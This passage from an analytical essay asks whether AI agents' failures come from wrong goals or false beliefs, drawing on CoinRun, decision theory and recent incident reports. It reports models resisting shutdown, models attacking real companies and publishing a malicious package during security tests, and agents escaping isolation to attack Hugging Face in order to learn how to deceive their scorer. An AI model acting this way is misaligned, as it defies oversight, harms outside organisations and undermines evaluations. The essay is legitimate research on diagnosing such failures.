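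*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gets closer to separating a wrong goal from a false belief. It studies GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it moves through a grid towards a target. The researchers trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Researchers can therefore ask whether a bad move would have been a good one if the map were accurate.

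In grids with a key but no door, the same model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the target and only one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in about 67% of runs. It may have been drawn to keys, or it may have suspected a locked door, since the prompt explained what keys and doors do. One could train a probe to look for doors. Finding a nonexistent door in the decoded map would support the false belief explanation, while finding none would strengthen the case for a wrong goal, or at least a habit.

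A probe can detect information that a network does not use, as may be the case with the CoinRun critic. To show that a decoded map works as a belief, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model's choices change accordingly. Earlier work that the paper cites suggests this is possible, at least in simple cases. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello developed a representation of the board that affected its output.

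### Repairing a world model and repairing a goal

If an agent's beliefs and goals are stored in separate parts of the network, repairing one has different effects from repairing the other. Under the rule from the fork, the agent goes right whenever *w* > (1 − 2*p*)*c*, where *p* is its credence that the rewarding coin is at the wall, and *w* and *c* are the values it puts on the wall and the coin. Repairing its world model sets *p* to 0. Repairing its goal sets *w* to 0 and *c* to 1.

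| Agent | After repairing the world model | After repairing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken coin-seeker (*p* = 0.9, *w* = 0, *c* = 1) | goes left | goes right |
| Wall-seeker (*p* = 0, *w* = 1, *c* = 0) | goes right | goes left |
| Slightly wrong about both (*p* = 0.3, *w* = 0.5, *c* = 1) | goes left | goes left |
| Badly wrong about both (*p* = 0.9, *w* = 2, *c* = 1) | goes right | goes right |

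Either repair fixes the third agent, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the repaired part was the only one at fault. The fourth agent needs both repairs, so a part can be at fault even when repairing it alone doesn't fix the agent.

Ngo and colleagues' warning that a better world model can make goal misgeneralization worse applies to the wall-seeker, which would reach the wall more reliably, but not to the mistaken coin-seeker. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents for which a better world model should reduce goal misgeneralization. These agents propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Some estimates are delusions, in which the agent favours a target it can't reach. The paper argues that correcting these delusions reduces both capability and goal misgeneralization, since the agent is less likely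 to choose a bad target. This claim is a comment on the method and wasn't measured separately, but the reasoning is sound for agents of this type, whose apparently wrong goal would be a false belief about what they can reach.

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* argues against expecting goal misgeneralization to fade as systems become more capable, even though they will presumably have fewer false beliefs. A system might learn exactly what people mean by "happiness" and be able to explain it, while the part that directs its actions aims at something else that went along with happiness in training. The correct belief would then make no difference to what the system pursued. The system would have a wrong goal in the full sense, and more information about happiness would not correct it.

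## Predicting an agent off-distribution when its beliefs are unknown

Even when developers have good reason to think they know an agent's goal, they may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because that also depends on what it expects its actions to lead to there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much of this uncertainty the agent's behaviour in training can remove.

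They assume that the agent maximizes a utility the observer can measure, and that it chooses as if it consulted a causal model of the world. Such a model has a set of variables and a rule for how each one depends on the others and on hidden factors. To find out what an intervention would do, one replaces the rule for the affected variable and leaves the other rules alone. The observer doesn't know the agent's model, but knows how often each outcome follows each decision in training. The analysis uses three terms:

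- An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that can follow each of its decisions there.
- The *preference gap* between two decisions is the utility the agent expects from one minus the utility it expects from the other. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1.
- An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model the agent might have makes some other decision better.

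Grounding is a generous assumption, since a grounded agent has no false beliefs about the effects of its decisions in training. But it may still have false beliefs about what would happen outside training.

### Two treatments

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The utility is 1 if the patient gets well and 0 otherwise. The outcome depends on the patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, and on hidden factors that divide patients into five groups of equal size. The system must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1.

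| Group | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | What works after the drug, model 1 | What works after the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B only | A only |

In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Both models match these frequencies and every other frequency that anyone could have recorded, but they differ on the drug. Under model 1, A will now work for 20% of patients and B for 80%, so the system should choose B. Under model 2, A will work for 80% and B for 40%, so it should choose A. Even if the system learned the exact effects of both treatments in training, it could have either model.

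To see how far such models can differ, consider the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1. The drug changes nothing for them, so B still works for all of them and A for half. The other 60% never had a blood pressure of 1 in training, so a model can predict anything about them. B may therefore work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere between 20% and 80%. The lowest possible preference gaps are

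B over A: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

A over B: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

Since both are negative, the system may prefer either treatment, and the observer can't rule out A or B.

### When a decision can be ruled out

Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation is exact. An observer can rule out a decision after an intervention if and only if some other decision does better at its worst than this one does at its best. Suppose that a share *q* of the training cases already had the value that the intervention sets, whichever decision the agent took. If B succeeded in a fraction *y*_B of those cases and A in a fraction *y*_A, and the agent knows nothing else about the case, we can rule out A when

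*q*·*y*_B > *q*·*y*_A + (1 − *q*).

In the example, *y*_B is 1 and *y*_A is 0.5, so *q* would have to be above two thirds. It is only 0.4.

A system's experience of several environments can help an observer predict its decisions. Suppose that the new drug sets both blood pressure and cholesterol to 1, and that only 40% of the original patients had both values. If the system is also grounded in a trial that fixed blood pressure alone, and 80% of the patients in that trial had a cholesterol value of 1, only 20% of cases remain open. With the same success rates, B is now better than A by at least 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, so we can rule out A. In general, the observer can use the highest lower limit that any environment gives for one decision and the lowest upper limit that any environment gives for the other.

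If the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, the observer can't rule anything out. The agent might believe that the change flipped every patient's blood pressure from its value in training. It would then have seen none of these patients' responses before, and the gap could be as low as −1. Telling the agent more about the change helps a little. If it learns that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40%, the limits for those patients are −0.55 for B over A and −1 for A over B.

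The limits also weaken if the agent's beliefs about training are only approximately true. Bellot and colleagues let the agent's probability for any event be off by up to 0.1. They estimate the lowest gaps at −0.55 and −0.88 by trying random examples. The exact values are −0.6 and −0.9, because the worst case shifts 0.1 of probability away from each treatment's known outcomes.

The fork is a much harder case than the medical example. If we treat it as a single decision, the intervention moves the rewarding coin to the left, and *q* is the share of training levels in which the coin was already there. That share is zero, or as close to zero as the theorem allows, so the gap between going left and going right can be as low as −1. An agent could want only the coin, have no false beliefs about its training levels, and still go right. This is so even though the theorem assumes that the agent knows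 about the intervention, much as the test with known chances assumed that the agent believed those chances. The mistaken coin-seeker hasn't noticed that the coin has moved, so its right turn is even easier to explain.

But these limits allow for anything a world model could contain, and real networks may be much more predictable. If the coin lies on the left in 2% of the training levels, the lower limit on the gap is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, which rules out almost nothing. Yet that small share greatly improved the behaviour of Langosco and colleagues' agents. To go right despite this training, an agent would have to believe that coins away from the wall bring a reward only in levels with some hidden feature. The two medical models differ for the same reason, as patients who naturally have a blood pressure of 1 may differ from the rest in ways nobody has recorded. If we could assume that they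 don't, they would be a fair sample, and the gap would be 0.5 in favour of B. Bellot and colleagues show that even a limited assumption of this kind narrows the range.

### When the goal is uncertain too

The system may also have formed its own idea of recovery, which differs from the one its developers measure. Suppose that when a patient gets well in training, the system counts this as a success with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. B is then sure to satisfy it in only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of cases. We have assumed nothing about how it counts patients who stay ill, so A might satisfy it every time. The lower limits become

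B over A: 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64

A over B: 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

If we know nothing about how the system's goal relates to the intended one, both limits drop to −1.

The missing 10% accounts for little of the fall from −0.4 to −0.64. Even if the system counted every recovery as a success, the limit would be −0.6, because the system might also count some illnesses as successes. If we also knew that it counted at least 90% of ill patients as failures, the limit would rise to −0.46. So it helps to know what the agent regards as failure as well as success.

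At the fork, the lower limit is already −1 for an agent with the intended goal, so allowing for a different goal can't lower it further. Judging by these limits alone, the agent's right turn is no reason to stop assuming that it wants the coin.

The same calculation suggests a test that could give such a reason. Suppose developers put the coin on the left in 80% of the training levels and at the wall in the rest, and the agent learns what each turn leads to in both kinds of level. For an agent that wants the coin, going left when the coin is on the left is better than going right by at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the agent goes right anyway, it has a different goal, plans badly, or isn't grounded. Any share above one half would work, but the developers would need separate evidence that the agent is grounded. This much training might also change the goal they wanted to examine.

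### What competence reveals about belief

We might hope to infer that an agent is grounded from the agent's success, instead of assuming it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that supports this inference for agents that can achieve many different goals.

The agents in the theorem take goals as instructions. A goal may be a sequence of steps, and it may offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

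Suppose we want to find out how likely a certain jump is to clear a pit. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways over its next ten jumps:

- start with a step to the left, then clear the pit at most six times
- start with a step to the right, then clear the pit more than six times

If the jump succeeds with probability 0.7, the agent has a 65% chance of clearing the pit more than six times, so a competent agent steps right. If we raise the dividing line to seven, the chance of exceeding it drops to 38%, so the agent steps left. We can infer from where it switches that the probability is about 0.7. These goals work like Ramsey's wagers, with the experimenter choosing what the agent wants.

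If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the estimate from such choices is off by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the possible error is about 0.075. But for a transition with probability 0.001 and the same *n* and δ, it is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. A very competent agent may therefore not know that a rare event can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is good only at goals one step away, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

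They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and grew more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that chooses between two alternatives by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. Simpler goals are also enough. For example, an agent that would rather aim for three successful jumps in a row than for one failed jump must believe the chance of a successful jump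 is above about 0.68.

The extended theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after the first step, an agent can pursue the goals in the proof by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. It only has to know which alternative is more likely. If the goals were about what the agent observes instead of the hidden states, even a perfect agent might not need to know how the underlying world works.

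### Competent at what?

The theorem offers some support for Davidson's idea that we should attribute mostly true beliefs. An agent that can achieve many distant goals in an environment must have a policy that encodes how the environment works, at least for common events. But the CoinRun agent was trained on a single goal, so its competence is much weaker evidence that its policy encodes how its environment works.

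Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real world, so the probabilities they recover are the true ones. They point out that if we assume only that the agent acts well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. We could then look for false beliefs by comparing the model with the real environment. But this works only if the agent adopts the goals we give it. Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume a world model to find the goal, so we can't use either method when we doubt both the agent's goal and its world model.

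The theorem also concerns new goals in the same environment, and an agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, one of which causes the other within the same step. The transition probabilities usually don't show which is the cause. An agent can reach every goal without knowing which it is, until someone intervenes on one of the variables. Similarly, an agent could have succeeded at every training level of the coin game without learning whether the reward depended on the coin or the wall.

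*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt as a way to extract an agent's world model from its behaviour when its utility is known. If an agent acts optimally under a large enough range of changes to its environment, its behaviour determines the causal relations and probabilities of everything that influences its utility.

This theorem doesn't rule out a false belief as the explanation for the CoinRun agent's right turn. The agent gets past obstacles in all kinds of levels, which might suggest that it must have an accurate causal model. But if its utility comes from the coin, its score at the fork is as bad as possible. It looks competent there only if we assume that it wants to reach the wall, which is the wrong-goal diagnosis itself. Even with that assumption, the theorem would guarantee accurate beliefs only about what affects reaching the wall, such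 as pits, enemies and jumps. The location of the rewarding coin doesn't affect that, so the theorem doesn't cover the belief in dispute.

False causal beliefs can also survive a long record of success. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a steady state in which an agent takes the action it considers best and its beliefs can account for the results, even if its causal model is wrong. In the paper's example, the Aitions pray every morning and conclude from the sunrise that their model of the world is correct. If they think the prayer brings the sunrise, they could discover their mistake by skipping it one morning. The mistaken coin-seeker, however, couldn't have discovered its mistake by exploring its training levels, because the coin was always at the wall.

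### Causal beliefs from preferences over interventions

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, ask what we can learn from someone's preferences if we initially know neither her causal beliefs nor her utilities. They consider preferences between interventions, including conditional ones such as "if inflation is high, raise interest rates". Suppose a central banker is indifferent between raising interest rates and raising them while also setting unemployment to 6%. Then either she thinks raising rates would bring unemployment to 6% anyway, or she doesn't care about the difference.

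They prove that if her preferences satisfy five axioms, some combination of a causal model, credences about external factors and a utility function accounts for all those preferences. One axiom requires that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Another rules out causal loops. A third requires her to be certain of the causal rules, although she may be unsure of the external factors. Her preferences determine the causal model uniquely if and only if, for every intervention and every other variable, there is exactly one value such that she would be indifferent to also setting the variable to that value. This condition fails if she doesn't care about some variable.

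Schenone's *Causality* (2018) had already given axioms under which preferences determine a unique graph with arrows from causes to effects, in a framework like Savage's. Halpern and Piermont also recover the rules that connect the variables. Unlike Savage, they don't separate states from outcomes, so a person's utility can depend on any variable, including the external factors.

That freedom makes the rescaling from Savage's theory possible again. No intervention can change the external factors, so we can assign different credences to them and adjust the utilities to compensate, without changing any preference. Halpern and Piermont therefore cannot claim uniqueness for the credences or utilities, and claim it only for the causal model.

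Still, preferences of this kind would separate a wrong goal from a false belief at the fork better than the right turn does. Suppose the agent could choose between these options:

- touch the object on the left
- touch it, and also somehow receive the benefit of touching the rewarding coin
- touch it, and somehow be denied that benefit

The mistaken coin-seeker, which gives the coin a 0.1 probability of being on the left, values these at 0.1, 1 and 0. A coin-seeker with true beliefs is indifferent between the first two and likes the third less, and a wall-seeker is indifferent between all three. But the choosy coin-seeker, which believes the coin is probably on the left but wants it far more when it is at the wall, assigns the same values as the mistaken one. The coin's location is an external factor here, so rescaling still hides the difference between these two agents.

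Richens and colleagues warn that theorems of this type may let us assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random. In practice, we also can't offer the CoinRun agent a choice between interventions on its reward, because it can only run and jump. Halpern and Piermont consider only single decisions, and expect sequences of decisions, such as a run through a level, to need further work.

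## Wrong aim or misunderstanding in language-model agents

The network in the coin game can only run and jump, but a language model can read instructions, answer questions and, in many cases, write out its reasoning before it acts. This gives its developers more evidence about why it did something they didn't want. They still have to work out whether it had the wrong goal or misunderstood what they were asking for. Researchers disagree about which explanation fits models that interfere with their own shutdown.

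### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the set-up. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems and use a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered further problems.

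The three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted the current task, and to 2% when the message added that this instruction took priority over any other.

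Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the whole conversation, than when it was in the user's message. They also found that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. That is well above the rates Thorstad gives for instructions in the user's message, so it probably comes from trials with the instruction in the system prompt.

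Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, which began as a response to an earlier report from Palisade Research, Schlatter and colleagues' organisation. The investigators ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if its very next action was to request another problem and so let the shutdown happen.

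| What the investigators told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Episodes in which it complied |
|---|---|
| that the next request would shut it down | 7% |
| the same, with an advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| the same, but with shutdown taking priority over all other instructions, and a reminder to keep requesting problems | 100% |
| the same, and that the shutdown would wipe it and replace it with a newer model | 100% |
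| to shut down, but only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

The first figure overstates the resistance, because the model often just tried to save its work or hand in its answers early. The investigators also tested o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, on the last three versions, and both models complied in all 500 episodes of each version. They conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a "survival drive" does.

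They don't claim that their wording would always work, or that the models have no preference for survival. A model that complies 1,000 times out of 1,000 may still resist in up to about 0.3% of cases, and one that complies 500 times out of 500 may resist in up to about 0.6%. When they tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, resistance fell less than it did with their own prompts.

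Thorstad uses both studies to argue that the evidence for dangerous shutdown resistance is weak. He notes that no model in these trials could have caused serious harm by continuing, that the models all did the same kind of task, and that most of the resistance under clear instructions came from Grok 4. He adds that DeepMind eliminated the resistance with still clearer instructions. But DeepMind didn't test those instructions on Grok 4, so this result is little evidence about the model whose behavior was hardest to explain.

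### What a clearer instruction changes

Suppose that a model has to choose between allowing the shutdown and finishing the maths. Let *q* be its credence that the user wants the shutdown to come first, and *h* the value it puts on doing what the user wants. Let *k* be any further value it puts on carrying on, either because it wants to finish the maths for its own sake or because it wants to survive. Allowing the shutdown is then worth *qh* and carrying on is worth (1 − *q*)*h* + *k*, so the model complies when

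(2*q* − 1)*h* > *k*.

A clearer instruction can raise *q* by correcting a false belief about what the user wants. It can also raise *h*, because training may have taught the model to care more about emphatic instructions than mild ones. Either change can make a resistant model comply, as three invented models show.

| Model | Before the clearer instruction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the user (*h* = 1, *k* = 0) | *q* = 0.3, so −0.4 < 0 and it resists | *q* = 0.95, so 0.9 > 0 and it complies |
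| Understands, but cares too little (*q* = 0.95, *k* = 0.5) | *h* = 0.4, so 0.36 < 0.5 and it resists | *h* = 1, so 0.9 > 0.5 and it complies |
| Is unsure, and also wants to carry on (*h* = 1, *k* = 0.5) | *q* = 0.6, so 0.2 < 0.5 and it resists | *q* = 0.95, so 0.9 > 0.5 and it complies |

In the third model, the instruction works entirely by correcting a belief, but the model still has an unwanted goal. It would resist again whenever it was less sure what the user wanted.

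DeepMind's result therefore doesn't show which of the three models Gemini 2.5 Pro resembles. It does show that *k* is less than *h* once the instruction is clear, because 2*q* − 1 can't be more than 1. This means that any other goal Gemini has is weaker than its goal of following a clear instruction, which is evidence against a strong survival drive.

In the version where the model had already handed in its answers, it had no maths left to do. Only a wish to survive could then contribute to *k*, and this wish was too weak to prevent compliance. This result doesn't distinguish a model that misunderstands the user from one that wants to finish the maths, because both would comply.

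The threat to wipe the model is harder to interpret. DeepMind included it to make a survival drive as strong as possible, but Thorstad treats it as a reason for the shutdown, and being given a reason could make the model more willing to comply. The model also may not have believed the threat. So the model's compliance is weaker evidence against a survival drive than it first appears.

DeepMind's clearest prompt also changed two things at once, giving shutdown priority and reminding the model to keep requesting problems. The investigators added the reminder because the model sometimes did nothing, thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. Their strict measure counted this as a failure, though it plainly came from a false belief about how to comply. We would need to test each change separately to see how much of the improvement from 84% to 100% came from correcting that belief.

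Grok 4 is the hardest case to explain as a simple misunderstanding. It still resisted shutdown in 67% of trials after reading that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, an instruction that leaves little doubt about what the user wants. The stronger wording added emphasis but hardly any information, yet resistance almost disappeared. This looks more like a change in *h* than in *q*. But Grok 4 might have understood the words and doubted that the user meant them, for example because it took the task for a puzzle.

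The effect of the system prompt doesn't fit either explanation well. A model that is trying to work out what people want has no obvious reason to give less weight to the developer's standing instructions. Perhaps it believes that a user's request overrides them. Or perhaps instructions nearer to the task have more influence on what it does, in which case the behavior may be a habit rather than the result of a belief or a goal.

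### The disagreement over instrumental goals

In a comment on DeepMind's write-up, a reader disputes that ambiguity is the explanation. The reader argues that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a capable model will tend to notice that it should stay on. In the reader's view, Gemini understood the situation well enough, and complied under the clearer prompt only because it gave more weight to explicit instructions than to this reasoning. The reader expects the reasoning to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that they can write an instruction against every harmful action it might lead to.

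One of the investigators replies that a model may resist shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its assigned task, or because training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The investigator thinks the first reason is enough to explain the results, and that the results provide no additional evidence for the second. The reader answers that the first is already the worrying kind of reasoning, and that it would become general if a model just applied it to more situations.

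The two largely agree about what Gemini did but disagree about how it would behave with longer tasks and less explicit instructions. That depends on whether *k* was zero and the model just misread the user, or *k* was positive and the instruction outweighed it. If *k* was zero, better information about what users want should be enough to prevent the problem, but if it was positive, the problem will return whenever the instruction is missing or the task matters more. Since DeepMind's prompts probably raised both *q* and *h*, we need other tests.

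### Tests that would separate the readings

Researchers could measure *q* directly by stopping an episode just after the shutdown notice and asking the model whether the user would rather have the shutdown or the answers. If it chooses the shutdown in nearly every case but resists when the episode continues, misunderstanding is a poor explanation. If it chooses the answers, or replies that it can't tell, misunderstanding becomes more likely. The model might answer insincerely. The question might also make it think harder about what the user wants, so researchers should ask a separate copy and leave the original undisturbed.

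They could also give the model information without an order. For example, the task files might include a note from the user saying that she already has the answers and needs the computer free by noon. If the model aims to do what the user wants, the note would raise its credence that the shutdown takes priority over the maths, and it should comply about as often as under an explicit command. The note would have less effect on a model that responds mainly to the force of an instruction. The opposite test would repeat the original instruction in capital letters, which adds force but hardly any information about which task comes first.

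If the model does want to carry on, researchers could test why by telling it that another system will finish the maths after the shutdown. This should remove its reason to carry on if its goal is to have the problems solved, but not if its goal is to survive. If the model can send the user a question without penalty, it should often ask when it is really unsure what she wants.

None of these tests is conclusive, because each depends on the model believing what it reads. A model that suspects the note is part of a puzzle may ignore it for that reason. But a model that misunderstands the user would have to behave differently in several tests from one that wants to finish the maths. If the results went against one of these explanations every time, we could keep that explanation only by attributing increasingly strange beliefs to the model.

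### Reading a model's written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same action. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to find a way to complete its main task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. These statements suggest that the task was its motive, though Google DeepMind doesn't rule out self-preservation as a further motive.

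The investigators also had Gemini classify its own reasoning, and people checked a sample of the results. In 33% of the failures without the advance warning, the reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Fewer failures occurred with the warning, but 89% of them included this doubt.

Per 1,000 episodes, this works out to about 930 failures without the warning and 160 with it. The warning cut the failures in which the model was suspicious by about half, from about 307 to 142, and cut the others from about 623 to 18. This fits the idea that most of the remaining failures came from doubt about whether the instruction was meant seriously. To confirm it, we would need to know how often the model was suspicious when it complied. If it was suspicious just as often then, the suspicion wouldn't explain why it failed.

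A sentence in the model's reasoning also has to be interpreted. "I need to complete my primary task" might express a goal, or a belief about what the user most wants. Someone who wants to please her employer and someone who loves the work could both write it. Davidson's interpreter faces a similar difficulty, because she has to work out what a speaker means and believes at the same time. We know roughly what the model's words mean because they are in English, but we don't know what role the thought plays in its choice.

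We also can't assume that the written reasoning causes the action. A model could choose an action in some other way and then write a plausible justification. The best check is to use the reasoning to make a prediction and see whether it comes true. DeepMind partly did this. The reasoning suggested that the model didn't know which instruction took priority, so the investigators told it, and it complied. That is evidence that the reasoning contained something relevant to the choice. But a model whose goal was to finish the maths would have written much the same thing and also complied, so we can't determine the model's goal from the successful prediction.

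### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. This happened in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed and affected three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each run, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into another machine. It was told in its prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

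These models therefore started with a false belief that their developers had given them. We can describe their choice with another simple inequality. Let *r* be a model's credence that a target is real and off limits, *d* how bad it considers attacking such a target, and *f* the value it puts on the flag. It continues when

*f* > *rd*.

With *f* = 1, a model with *d* = 50 continues as long as *r* is below 0.02, while a model with *d* = 0.5 continues even if it is certain that the target is real. If both start out believing the prompt, they behave alike until they see evidence that the target is real, at which point the model with *d* = 50 should stop and the other should continue.

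All three models in the incidents came across such evidence, and each responded differently. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and got into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. This is good evidence that a false belief explains its earlier behaviour, because the behaviour changed when the belief did. Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have before stopping.

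Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four of its runs, it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real and continued anyway, so a false belief about whether the company was real can't explain why it continued. A different false belief may explain two of the runs, in which the model wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise.

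Anthropic concludes that whenever a model knew a system was real and kept going, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's detailed account mentions such reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model may have made the same assumption without writing it down, or it may have given too little weight to the fact that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic also says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That seems right if it means a goal unrelated to the exercise, but this finding doesn't rule out a model that pursues the flag as instructed and puts too little value on avoiding harm to others.

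The third model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this was the real internet. It then persuaded itself that this was a simulation, because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections and because the computers gave the year as 2026. (The real date may well look invented to a model whose training data ended earlier.) When automated scanners installed the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

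Mythos 5 seemed to have a concern for real systems and a false belief about where it was. But it explained away a lot of evidence against that belief, and the belief was convenient because it let the model keep going for the flag. A person who wants something badly enough may become convinced that it is permitted. If that happened here, the false belief led to the attack, but the model's goal helped produce that belief.

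One could test this by showing the same model the same evidence, without a flag to find, and asking whether the system is real. If it says yes, but concludes that the system is simulated whenever there is a flag to find, its goal is distorting its beliefs. If it makes the same mistake both times, it is just bad at recognising the real internet. Anthropic doesn't blame the false belief alone. It says that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed, and it plans more training on this point.

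The three incidents differed in task and target as well as model, so they can't show that newer models respond better to such evidence. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but that more testing is needed. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and when it disclosed the incidents it was arranging for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review all the transcripts.

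### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

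The agents' task was to capture a flag by exploiting one specific weakness in a piece of software. Many of them couldn't do this, because the weakness couldn't be used to get the flag. They soon found other ways to work out what the flag must be. But the instructions said that other approaches would fail, and a research paper about the test led the agents to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so they could deceive it.

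The scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flag they had already worked out. If they had known this, most of them would presumably have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. A false belief was therefore an important part of the explanation, but correcting it wouldn't have made them do what OpenAI wanted. They would still have cheated, though less harmfully, by submitting a flag they knew they had obtained illegitimately.

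Wijk and colleagues don't say whether the agents thought Hugging Face was simulated, but in the reasoning they quote, the agents treat it as real and outside the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another mentioned a "massive real HF security breach". The investigators searched 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended, and found that the agents often said so. They saw no case where an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of the task.

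This makes the false-belief reading much weaker here than in Anthropic's incidents. An agent that writes that an action is out of scope, and then continues because its task is impossible and its peers are doing it, doesn't seem confused about what its developers want. One could still argue that agents mistook requests on the message board for legitimate instructions, since OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, and some of them treated the board as an authority that could approve or forbid a step.

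To find out the agents' motives, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
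| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the target software | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues warn that they had no time to check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, did the classifying. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

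Many agents also took risks for the benefit of others, such as running experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. For several of them, this is weaker evidence of a goal beyond their own score than it appears, because they thought they had already lost that chance and so had little to give up by helping. They expected the scorer to see that they had come across the flag illegitimately. This belief was also false, since the scorer didn't check transcripts. The better evidence of concern for other agents is that most shared their discoveries freely, often with no clear benefit to their own task.

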